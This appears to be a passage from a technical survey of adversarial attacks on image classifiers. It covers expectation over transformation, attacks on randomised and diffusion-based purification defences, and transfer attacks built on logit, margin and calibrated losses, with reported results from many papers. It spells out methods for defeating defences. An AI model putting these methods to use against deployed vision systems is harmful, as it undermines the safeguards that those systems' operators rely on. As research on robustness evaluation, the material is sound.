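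They then attacked ten three-dimensional models with 20 random targets each. The average success rate over simulated poses was 83.4%, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points, so the attack worked much less often on some objects. Finally, they added printing errors and camera noise to the sampled transformations, printed two of the objects in colour, and photographed each one 100 times. The classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and as a turtle in two. It labelled the baseball as an espresso in 59 and correctly in ten.

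These survival rates are far above what static attacks usually achieve, and the attack reached them without an explicit margin. Athalye and colleagues did not test a margin, so the results don't rule out that one would have helped. They found that surviving a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation, and that withstanding rotation, shifts and rescaling together requires a larger one than withstanding rotation alone.

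The method also works without access to gradients, but it needs many queries. In *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) estimated the gradient of the same averaged log-probability from a classifier's output probabilities. On ten images, their examples kept the target label in 95.7% of random rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. Each image took 3.78 million queries on average, about 150 times as many as an ordinary targeted attack on the same type of network, even though the perturbation budget was twice as large.

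### Where to put the average

EOT computes a loss for each draw and averages the losses. An attack could instead average the classifier's outputs over the draws and compute one loss from the result. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, compared four versions. Written for a target class $t$, with $z_j$ for the logits after a random transformation, an attack would minimise:

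- the average of the cross-entropies, $-\mathbb{E}[\log P_t]$, as in EOT;
- the cross-entropy of the average probability, $-\log \mathbb{E}[P_t]$;
- the cross-entropy of the average logits, where the softmax comes after the averaging;
- the negative margin of the average logits, $\max_{j \neq t} \mathbb{E}[z_j] - \mathbb{E}[z_t]$.

These versions give different weights to the same draws. For a single draw, the gradient of $\log P_t$ is $(1-P_t)\nabla s$, where $s$ is the softened margin. Over $n$ draws, EOT therefore follows

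$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \big(1 - P_t^{(k)}\big)\nabla s^{(k)}.$$

When the attack averages the cross-entropy loss over draws, a draw where the target has a probability of 0.01 gets 99 times the weight of one where it has 0.99, so the attack concentrates on the transformations where it still fails. If it averages the probabilities before computing the loss, each draw's weight is proportional to $P_t^{(k)}(1-P_t^{(k)})$, which is largest when the target's probability is near 0.5 and tiny when it is near 0. All draws get equal weight if the attack averages the logits before computing either cross-entropy or a margin, or if it computes an uncapped margin for each draw and averages the results.

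EOT's weighting is reversed for an untargeted attack, because the factor $1-P_y$ is close to 1 on draws that are already misclassified and close to 0 on draws that the classifier still gets right with confidence. The table shows how each version weights three draws, assuming two classes and gradients $\nabla s$ of equal length.

| Wrong class's margin on the draw | Average of losses, targeted | Average of losses, untargeted | Average of probabilities | Average of logits |
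|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (succeeding) | 1.2% | 65.5% | 6.2% | 33.3% |
| 0 (tied) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 87.6% | 33.3% |
| −4 (failing) | 65.5% | 1.2% | 6.2% | 33.3% |

An untargeted EOT attack can thus raise its objective without causing misclassification on any more draws. Reducing the true class's probability from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-9}$ on a draw that already succeeds adds 9.2 to that draw's loss. Reducing it from 0.9 to 0.4 on another draw adds only 0.8, even though this reduction may change the label.

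Weighting all draws equally also has a drawback, because large margins on easy draws can hide failures on hard ones. Suppose one image has a margin of 30 on half the draws and −10 on the rest, while another has a margin of 2 on every draw. The first has the larger average margin, 10 against 2, but succeeds on only half the draws. The second does better under EOT's targeted objective, with an average cross-entropy of 0.13 against 5.0. Capping each draw's margin at $\kappa$ before averaging has a similar effect, because draws that have reached the cap no longer contribute to the gradient.

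Averaging logits can even put the target class ahead when it loses on every draw. For example, the target's logit might always be 3, while dog and cat have logits of 4 and 0 on half the draws and 0 and 4 on the other half. The target then leads by 1 on the average logits, although dog or cat wins each draw. The target would also lose if the defender averaged probabilities, with 0.27 against 0.37 for each rival.

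Which average an attacker should use depends partly on how the defender reaches a decision. *Stochastic Security* (2020) points out that a defence which averages its outputs over all random draws is a fixed function of the image, even though each draw is random. The attacker then has to fool that function, which a few sampled draws may approximate badly. Sitawarin and colleagues' defence averages softmax probabilities, so an attack that also averages probabilities matches it most closely, but averaging logits worked better in their tests.

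### Noisy gradients

A limited number of draws gives only a noisy estimate of the average gradient, and signed steps are sensitive to that noise. If a pixel's true average gradient is 1 and single draws are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 5, one draw gives the right sign only 58% of the time. Averaging ten draws raises this to 74%, and averaging 100 raises it to 98%.

Taking more steps with one draw each can be a better use of computation than averaging several draws per step. In this example, 100 steps with one draw each would move the pixel a net 16 steps in the right direction, while ten steps with ten draws each would move it about five. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, found the same advantage in practice. They repeated published EOT attacks on five randomised defences with one draw per step,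 adjusting the step size and number of steps, and still succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images. Breaking random resizing and padding took 200 gradient computations instead of 30,000. They conclude that an iterative attack already averages over draws from one step to the next, and that EOT helps only when the defence is random enough.

Estimates of how many random draws are enough differ. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) reports no significant gain from more than ten per step. But raising the number from five to 20 further reduced the accuracy of a 2025 random-filter defence, also called *DRIFT* but unrelated to the robot attack of that name, by 5.8 points at an L∞ budget of 1/255 and by about 19 points at budgets of 4/255 to 8/255.

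A defender cannot simply keep adding randomness, because the classifier must still recognise the transformed images. Gao and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with inputs that consist of one number, centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1. If that number also has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can shift the input by 0.5, their formulas give these results:

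| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% |
| Random shift, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 85.7% |
| Random shift, classifier retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% |
| Retrained, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% |

Retraining and voting recover the lost accuracy and remove the protection along with it.

### Thirty-three transformations on Imagenette

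Sitawarin and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of objectives under heavy randomness. They started from Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), a defence that applies a random selection of image operations in random order. Its designers had tested it with an attack that trained a small network to imitate each operation and used that network's gradients. Some imitations were poor. For example, cropping can move pixels much further than the network could reproduce.

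Replacing the imitations with exact gradients made the attack much stronger. On a version of the defence with only differentiable operations, EOT with cross-entropy left 65.28% accuracy using the imitations and 26.06% using exact gradients. With the same objective, even computing the gradient as if every operation did nothing worked better than the imitations, leaving 41.25%.

Sitawarin and colleagues then built a stronger defence from a pool of 33 types of operation, including noise, blur, colour changes and compression, and tuned the operations' settings by automated search. A ResNet-34 classified 20 transformed copies of each image and averaged the probabilities. Its accuracy without an attack was 89.04% on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives its accuracy under untargeted PGD at an L∞ budget of 16/255, with ten draws per step.

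| Objective | 50 steps | 200 steps | 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of cross-entropies (EOT) | 82.3% | 73.4% | 71.7% |
| Cross-entropy of average probabilities | 82.4% | 71.1% | 65.1% |
| Margin of average logits | 80.7% | 66.1% | 58.3% |

The margin attack did best at every length of search and gained more from extra draws. When the number of draws per step rose from 5 to 20 at 200 steps, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 62.5% under the margin attack but rose slightly under EOT, from 74.8% to 76.1%.

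However, cross-entropy on average logits was about as strong as the margin, so much of the benefit came from averaging the logits before applying a loss. Comparing the target or true class with a single rival added little. Averaging the logits may have helped partly because it weights all draws equally. EOT would have concentrated on draws that already succeeded, because these attacks were untargeted.

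Sitawarin and colleagues explain the ranking by the variance of the gradients, which was highest for EOT and lowest for the margin. But they calculate this variance from the signed gradients of single draws. With only one draw, averaging losses and averaging probabilities are the same, so the measure cannot capture the effect of switching between them. They also describe the margin as linear, which would make its sampled gradient correct on average, but this holds only while the same class remains the strongest rival.

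A more serious problem for the comparison is that the EOT baseline drew a new order of operations for every copy of the image, whereas all the other attacks used one order for all the copies within a step. When Sitawarin and colleagues gave EOT a single order per step too, accuracy fell from 70.79% to 51.44%. This drop is larger than the difference between EOT and the margin in the table. The comparison between average probabilities and the margin does not have this problem, because both used a single order per step. The difference there was 6.8 points at 800 steps, and it reflects both the move from probabilities to logits and the change of loss.

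The final attack reduced accuracy to 6.34%, compared with 70.79% for standard EOT. Besides using the margin of average logits as its objective, it gives less weight to gradients that pass through the network's residual blocks. It also uses aggregated momentum, which combines several running averages of past gradients and so pools draws from many steps. The new objective and modified gradients left 51% accuracy without momentum, while momentum without the new objective left 23%. Momentum therefore had the largest effect, but adding the other changes removed most of the remaining accuracy.

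The combined changes to the attack made much less difference on CIFAR-10. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, standard EOT reduced accuracy from 81.12% to 33.83%, and the final attack reduced it to 29.91%.

### Stopping after one lucky draw

AutoAttack, the standard collection of attacks, barely lowered the Imagenette defence's accuracy. Accuracy was 85.46% with ten draws per step, and 88.62% in AutoAttack's special mode for randomised models with 20 draws. Both modes include an attack based on the difference-of-logits ratio, so a margin objective alone did not help.

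Sitawarin and colleagues attribute part of the failure to the stopping rule. To save time, AutoAttack usually stops on an image as soon as the classifier gets it wrong. That is enough for a fixed classifier, but a randomised one may have erred by chance and can return the correct label on another draw. An attack on a randomised defence needs to continue after the first error and raise the share of draws that the classifier gets wrong, much as an attacker who sets $\kappa$ above zero continues after the label flips.

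The stopping rule does not fully explain the higher accuracy. Even when a single misclassification during the attack counted as breaking the image, accuracy fell only to 77.34%, which is still higher than under ordinary EOT.

### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a later defence, stacks copies of an image with random noise at several resolutions and takes predictions from several layers of the network. An operation called CrossMax rescales these predictions and takes the third-highest score for each class across the layers. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, attacked the defence in stages at an L∞ budget of 8/255, using 100 test images from each dataset.

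| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with many steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Adding transfer from a model without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Adding EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Adding more steps, more draws and a hinge loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The hinge loss is Carlini and Wagner's capped margin. It was introduced along with up to 400 steps and up to 100 draws per step, so its share of the last improvement is unknown. CrossMax had made the gradients misleading. Replacing it with a plain average during the search, then using the resulting images against the full defence, gave the largest single improvement on CIFAR-10, 21 points.

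A second attack by the same team kept cross-entropy and reached 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100. Its advantages over the first included adaptive step sizes and a budget that shrank from three times the limit to the limit itself. Still, the two attacks differed by about two points, which is comparable to the variation between repeated runs, so defeating most of this defence did not require a margin-based objective.

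These corrected figures come from a 2025 revision. In the original version, each stage of the attack measured its budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image, which allowed perturbations up to ten times too large.

### Compression inside the loop

JPEG compression at a known quality is deterministic, so an attack can account for it without averaging over random transformations. When the robot attack *DRIFT* included compression in its search, its success against quality 50 rose from 2% to 28.7%. This is useful evidence that knowing the transformation can help an attack without widening a margin, because *DRIFT* involves no classes and therefore has no margin. It maximises the change in the first of the ten denoising steps that the robot model uses to produce its movements.

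The compression-aware patch remained far weaker than the same kind of patch without compression, which succeeded almost every time. The static patch was less fragile on the longest robot tasks, where it still caused 16% to 21% of normally successful runs to fail at quality 10, the strongest compression tested.

### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion-based purification replaces simple filters with a generative model. The defender adds Gaussian noise to the image, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise in many small steps, and classifies the result. The noise is meant to mask the perturbation so that the model rebuilds a natural image. Because the noise is random, the same input can get different labels on different runs.

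*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests this explanation by giving the attacker the random draws. It concludes that the defence works mainly because randomness hides the effective attack directions, and that the defence can do little to remove perturbations. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also finds that purification rarely restores the original image and more often suppresses or redirects the perturbation. The earlier filter model, in which a fixed fraction of the perturbation survives, therefore describes purification poorly.

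How often an attack has to succeed depends on the setting. If each purification independently gives the wrong label with probability 0.2, an attacker who can submit the same image ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. A defender who purifies ten copies of the image and takes a majority vote would be wrong only 0.6% of the time. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports accuracy in both settings, as worst-case accuracy in the first and majority-vote accuracy in the second.

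They also corrected errors in how earlier attacks computed gradients through the purifier. The table gives accuracy with two well-known purifiers on CIFAR-10, at an L∞ budget of 8/255 and with ten purifications per image.

| Purifier | Worst case, earlier gradients | Worst case, corrected gradients | Majority vote, corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 36.91% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP | 31.05% | 7.03% | 16.80% |

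The gradients mattered even more for MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its reported accuracy under attack was 92.67%. When the attack used gradients through the guidance, with 128 draws for both the attack and the evaluation, accuracy fell to 2.73% in the worst case and 25.78% by majority vote.

Kassis and colleagues' theoretical analysis uses an attack that lowers the true class's average probability, with no term for a rival class. Their main experiments vary the gradients, the evaluation and the form of the perturbation, but don't show whether a margin loss would do better than cross-entropy. They also tested an attack from *DiffHammer*, in which Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued that EOT averages conflicting gradients from purifications that do not share a weakness, and that an attack should concentrate on the vulnerable purifications.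 With corrected gradients, this selective attack left 38.28% majority-vote accuracy on DiffPure, or three fewer correctly classified images out of 256 than equal averaging left. On GDMP it did worse than equal averaging, leaving 25.39% accuracy against 16.80%.

An attacker can ignore JPEG compression or mild blurring when computing gradients, because the filter's output stays close to its input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* shows that this approximation does not work well for diffusion purifiers, because they change even clean images too much. Exact gradients, however, require a lot of computation. Räber and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD with EOT against a weakened purifier with only nine diffusion steps. The attack reduced worst-case accuracy to 14.1% on 64 images, but it took two days on two data-centre GPUs.

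Majority voting still protected many images from these attacks, so Kassis and colleagues developed a low-frequency attack. It passes the perturbation through adjustable smoothing filters, which makes neighbouring pixels change together. Random noise masks these broad patterns less easily than isolated pixel changes. Under majority voting, the attack reduced accuracy to at most 3.13% on CIFAR-10, even with 128 purified copies per image, and at most 0.39% on ImageNet. Its perturbation budget is not equal to that of the earlier attacks, because it limits perceptual difference instead of L∞ distance, which allows larger changes to individual pixels.

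In *TARO* (2026), the same attack reduced the accuracy of two standard purifiers to 0.0%. The paper proposes a purifier that optimises the image using a diffusion model. This purifier remained substantially more accurate, both when the attack targeted it directly and when the attacker reused images made against another purifier.

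## Margins and transfer to other models

An adversarial example transfers when it also fools a model that the attacker did not use to make it. The attacker crafts the example on a surrogate model and submits it to another model, the victim. Transfer and input transformations both test whether the example still works when the function that computes the logits changes, either because a fixed filter or random transformation is placed before the classifier or because the network has different weights.

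The earlier filter model also applies to transfer. Suppose the surrogate and the victim are both linear, and the gradients of their margins have the same length but point in directions an angle $\theta$ apart. A perturbation along the surrogate's gradient then raises the victim's margin by $\cos\theta$ times as much as the surrogate's, so $\cos\theta$ replaces $\rho$, the fraction of the effect that a filter keeps. At 60 degrees the victim's margin rises half as much as the surrogate's, so an image that starts at a margin of −10 on both models needs a $\kappa$ above 10 to fool the victim. At 90 degrees the perturbation doesn't change the victim's margin, so no $\kappa$ is large enough.

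### The confidence setting on a second digit classifier

Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST models, each on half of the training data, and attacked the first with $\kappa$ between 0 and 40. Success on the second model rose roughly linearly until $\kappa$ reached about 20, then levelled off near 100%. When they trained the second model with defensive distillation, success reached 100% only at $\kappa = 40$. Here $\kappa$ refers to the margin on the undistilled surrogate, so the distilled model's very large logits do not explain the difference. Carlini and Wagner recommend testing any proposed defence with high-confidence examples from an undefended model. Their experiment let the perturbation grow with $\kappa$, so it does not show that a larger margin would help at a fixed distance.

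Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, tried the same approach on the MNIST model that Mądry's group had trained to withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.3. They crafted examples on undefended networks of the same design, using one surrogate or three at once. The table shows how often Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack made the defended model predict a randomly chosen target class.

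| κ | One surrogate | Mean L2 | Three surrogates | Mean L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.11 | 1.1% | 2.48 |
| 30 | 4.8% | 3.24 | 69.4% | 4.86 |
| 50 | 51.5% | 5.46 | 92.9% | 8.04 |
| 70 | 75.8% | 7.50 | 34.8% | 10.88 |

The attack succeeded more often, and with a smaller perturbation, when it used three surrogates and a margin of $\kappa = 30$ than when it used one surrogate and a margin of $\kappa = 50$.

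Sharma and Chen do not discuss the drop at $\kappa = 70$. At that setting the largest pixel change averaged 0.994, almost the full range, so the attack may often have failed to reach the required margin on all three surrogates. Untargeted success stayed at 99%, which fits this explanation because an untargeted attack only needs to reach whichever wrong class is easiest to reach.

The iterative gradient sign method reached 75.1% targeted success with three surrogates, at an L2 distance of 7.41. The margin attack came close to that success rate at an L2 distance of 4.86. But the gradient sign method is designed to limit L∞ distance rather than L2 distance. All the successful attacks also went far beyond the L∞ limit of 0.3 that the defence was trained for.

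### Raising only the target's logit

Targeted attacks transfer much less easily between ImageNet classifiers. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, improved them by replacing the cross-entropy with the "logit loss",

$$L = -z_t.$$

This loss has a slope of −1 with respect to the target's logit at every step, so its gradient doesn't fade as the cross-entropy's does. The attacks used 1,000 images and an L∞ budget of 16/255. The table shows targeted success on a DenseNet-121 for examples crafted on a ResNet-50.

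| Objective | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| Logit loss | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |

Most earlier studies had stopped after 20 steps or fewer, when the two objectives still perform about equally well.

The logit loss's advantage over cross-entropy depends on the task. Cross-entropy had the higher success rate when the target was already the second most likely class (89.9% against 83.8%), but the logit loss did better when it was the least likely class (52.8% against 25.1%). With several surrogates, some similar in design to the victim, the two losses averaged 87.7% and 88.1% after 100 steps. On Google's commercial image-recognition service, the logit loss produced the target label for 18 of 100 images and cross-entropy for 7, but each removed the correct label from 51.

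The logit loss includes no competing class, so adding the same positive number to every logit improves it without changing any probability. Zhao and colleagues found that Carlini and Wagner's margin objective transferred consistently worse than the logit loss. This counts against the claim that the lead over the runner-up makes an example durable.

*Logit Margin Matters* nevertheless traces the gain to the margin. Measured on 50 examples, the target's average lead over its 20 strongest competitors kept growing under the logit loss but stalled under cross-entropy. The paper also gives a reason why an objective without competitors can widen a lead. A network computes each logit by multiplying its final features by a weight vector for that class, and in an ImageNet classifier these vectors add up to almost zero. Apart from the constant added to each logit, the average logit is then close to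 zero too, so

$$z_t \approx z_t - \frac{1}{K}\sum_j z_j.$$

The logit loss therefore raises the target's lead over the average class instead of its lead over the runner-up.

### Temperature, margin and angle

To keep the margin growing, *Logit Margin Matters* proposes three calibrations. The first two rescale the logits before computing the cross-entropy, while the third replaces the loss:

- Temperature calibration divides every logit by a constant, $\tilde z_i = z_i / T$.
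- Margin calibration divides every logit by the current lead of the highest logit over the second-highest, $\tilde z_i = z_i / (z_{(1)} - z_{(2)})$.
- Angle calibration minimises $-\dfrac{W_t^\top \phi}{\lVert W_t\rVert\,\lVert\phi\rVert}$, where $\phi$ is the vector of final features and $W_t$ is the target's weight vector. This turns the features towards the target's weights, regardless of their length.

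A higher temperature $T$ makes the attack's gradient weight the competing classes more evenly, as in the rescaled cross-entropy attack of Yu and colleagues. If one competitor's logit is 5 above another's, the stronger one gets 148 times as much weight at $T = 1$, 2.7 times at $T = 5$ and 1.05 times at $T = 100$. The gradient's direction approaches that of the logit loss as $T$ rises and that of the logit margin as $T$ falls towards zero.

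Margin calibration divides all the logits by the current margin, as a temperature would, and despite its name does not single out the runner-up. Once the attack succeeds, the target's calibrated lead is therefore always exactly 1. This keeps the target's calibrated probability below $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%, so the gradient does not fade.

The table shows targeted success on DenseNet-121 after 300 steps, for two surrogates.

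| Objective | ResNet-50 surrogate | VGG-16 surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, T = 0.5 | 19.5% | 0.1% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 1 | 42.7% | 0.3% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 77.8% | 7.8% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 20 | 74.3% | 13.8% |
| Logit loss | 71.8% | 13.9% |
| Margin calibration | 76.5% | 14.5% |
| Angle calibration | 77.2% | 0.5% |

Transfer was worst at the lowest temperature, where the attack concentrates most on the strongest competitors. This agrees with the poor result for Carlini and Wagner's objective, but a low temperature also shrinks the gradient sooner. Signed steps discard the gradient's size, but if an attack with momentum adds up successive gradients without first scaling them to equal length, the large early gradients can outweigh the small later ones and keep the search moving in its old direction. The temperature results do not show how much of the worse transfer comes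 from this effect and how much from the change in weighting.

No calibration was best in every test. Angle calibration worked well with ResNet-50 as the source model but barely worked with VGG-16, and the paper does not explain why. With the least likely class as the target, angle calibration reached 66.3% and a temperature of 10 reached 62.5%, compared with 52.4% for the logit loss and 23.0% for margin calibration. Ordinary cross-entropy reached 7.0% in this test, whereas Zhao and colleagues had reported 25.1%, even though the two papers report similar results for the logit loss. Comparisons with cross-entropy therefore depend heavily on the implementation.

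The choice of loss made little difference against two adversarially trained ImageNet networks. The logit loss, a temperature of 5 and margin calibration each succeeded on at most 1.7% of images with any of the four surrogates.

### A temperature for each image

An attacker with a new surrogate would not know which calibration to use. Weng, Luo and Li (2024), in *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration*, attribute the differences to how widely the logits spread, which varies between networks and between images. They divide each image's logits by

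$$C = \frac{z_{(1)} - \mu}{\sigma T},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that image's logits and $T$ is 2 for every surrogate. If the highest logit is ten standard deviations above the mean, $C$ is 5, which is the same as a temperature of 5. Among 1,000 logits, none can be more than about 31.6 standard deviations above the mean, so $C$ always stays below 16. The formula thus keeps the temperature out of the very high range, where the attack becomes the logit loss.

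Calibrating the logits with $C$ does not remove their scale. Doubling every logit doubles both $z_{(1)} - \mu$ and $\sigma$, so $C$ stays the same and the calibrated logits double too. Margin calibration would cancel the doubling.

The table gives average targeted success over sixteen models. "Best earlier calibration" is whichever of margin calibration, a temperature of 5, or a temperature of 10 worked best for each surrogate.

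| Surrogate | Logit loss | Best earlier calibration | Normalised calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.8% | 37.3% | 37.8% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 55.7% | 58.8% | 60.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 24.2% | 25.7% | 26.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 9.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% |

Normalised calibration spares the attacker the choice, but it improves on the best earlier method by at most 1.8 points. The averages include the surrogate as one of the sixteen models. When Inception-v3 is the surrogate, the attack's near-certain success on it contributes about 6 of the average's 9 points, so average transfer to the other fifteen models was about 3%.

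### Resizing and padding during the attack

A large margin on the surrogate may depend on exactly where each pixel falls. Input diversity, which Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, introduced, makes the attack rely less on such details. It adds one operation to each step of an iterative attack:

1. With probability 0.5, enlarge the current image from 299 by 299 pixels to a random size below 330, and place it at a random position in a black frame of 330 by 330 pixels. Otherwise leave it unchanged.
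2. Compute the loss on the result and carry the gradient back to the pixels of the original-sized image.
3. Update that image, trim it to the budget and draw again.

Unlike expectation over transformation, the attack samples one transformation per step and does not average over several. Its purpose also differs, since the victim model need not resize its inputs.

Xie and colleagues added input diversity to Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attack with $\kappa$ fixed at 10. Both versions fooled the surrogate, an Inception-v3, on every image. Success on Inception-v4 rose from 5.7% to 16.8%, and with a ResNet-152 as the surrogate, success on Inception-v3 rose from 11.4% to 33.0%. With the same required margin, adversarial examples transferred about three times as often when the search had to maintain that margin on resized images. Some of the gain may come from larger perturbations, because this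 attack has no fixed budget and the results do not include distances.

The gradient sign attack has a fixed budget, and its success rate on Inception-v4 rose from 14.8% to 35.5%. Xie and colleagues also tested it on three leading defences from a 2017 competition, using eight surrogates and budgets from 4/255 to 16/255.

| Defence | Without input diversity | With input diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising network | 14.0% | 22.7% |
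| Random resizing and padding | 35.6% | 58.4% |
| JPEG, rotation, shifts and zoom | 30.9% | 48.0% |

The gain was largest against the defence that uses the same operations as the attack, but it was almost as large against the defence that uses JPEG compression, which the attack never simulated. The attack used cross-entropy as its objective throughout, so these examples became more resistant to processing without a margin term.

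### Separate gains from losses and transformations

Zhao and colleagues used input diversity in their comparison of losses, so the logit loss improved attacks that already included input diversity. They also found that, of the three techniques they combined, only input diversity produced substantial targeted transfer by itself. An experiment would have to vary both the loss and input diversity to test whether their improvements overlap.

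*Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) comes close to such a test. It cuts the image into sixteen blocks and picks nine at random at each step. It places each of the nine on its own blank background, then attacks them and the whole image together, all with the same target. The table shows the average targeted success rate on four victim models for examples crafted on a ResNet-50. Every attack in the table includes ordinary input diversity.

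| Objective | Whole image only | With separate blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 21.1% | 36.8% |
| Logit loss | 38.6% | 49.7% |
| Calibrated loss from *Logit Margin Matters* | 39.9% | 51.3% |
| Logit loss, also lowering strong competitors | 40.9% | 54.0% |

Switching from cross-entropy to the logit loss adds 17.5 points, and attacking blocks adds 15.7. Doing both adds 28.6, somewhat less than the sum of 33.2, so the gains are mostly additive. The comparison does not hold compute equal, because the block version processes ten images at every step instead of one.

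The last two rows are more relevant to the margin. The calibrated loss beats the logit loss by 1.3 points here and by 0.2 with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, but is slightly worse with VGG-16 and Inception-v3. These differences are smaller than the original paper's results suggest. Explicitly lowering the logits of the true class and other strong competitors adds between 0.2 and 2.4 points, depending on the surrogate. Lowering competitors' logits therefore seems to help a little when the attack already raises the target's logit effectively.

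Weng and colleagues made a broader comparison, applying their normalised loss to seven base attacks on four surrogates. It beat the logit loss in 24 of the 28 combinations, by at most 5.0 points. It did worse in the other four, which all used a base attack that darkens copies of the image. Weng and colleagues suspect that the darkening disturbs the size of the features. Changing the base attack had a much larger effect. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the logit loss throughout, average success rose from 24.7% with ordinary input diversity to 58.2% with a method that mixes features from other images into the network's intermediate layers.

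The pattern was similar on two defended groups of CIFAR-10 networks. Feature mixing raised targeted success from 13.5% to 54.9% on one group and from 14.9% to 59.3% on the other. An improved form of mixing reached 61.2% and 69.9%. Adding the normalised loss raised these figures to 62.0% and 71.0%.

### Features that only the surrogate uses

The earlier example of coarse and fine patterns also applies to transfer if we replace the blur with a victim model that does not use the fine pattern. The steepest perturbation then achieves a wide margin on the surrogate but fails on the victim, because that margin comes from the fine pattern.

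Zeng and colleagues mapped the image regions that contributed most to the target class in different networks, to see whether the regions matched. For adversarial examples crafted on VGG-16 with the cross-entropy loss, the regions that mattered to VGG-16 covered only 38% of those that mattered to a ResNet-50 and 25% of those that mattered to Inception-v3, averaged over 200 images. Attacking blocks raised the coverage to 65% and 50%, and transfer also rose. The maps only roughly indicate which features a network uses.

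Changing the surrogate tests the idea without changing the objective or the budget. Zeng and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 with a version trained to withstand very small adversarial perturbations. Other researchers had found that models trained this way learn features that transfer better. Average success on the same four victims rose from 38.6% to 46.0% with the logit loss, and from 21.1% to 26.2% with the cross-entropy. On VGG-16, however, success with the logit loss fell from 61.9% to 55.9%.

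*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2024), by the same team, describes a way to make the choice of loss matter less. The team adjusted finished adversarial examples for about ten more steps to strengthen features in a middle layer that support the target class. They identified these features by covering random patches of the image and averaging the gradients of the target's logit, which is meant to filter out features specific to the surrogate. They then averaged the images from the successive steps. For examples crafted on DenseNet-121 and tested on VGG-16, success rose from 11.3% to 50.3% with cross-entropy, from 37.1% to 53.2% with the logit loss and from 33.5% to 56.6% with the calibrated loss. The logit loss's lead over cross-entropy shrank from 25.8 points to 2.9.
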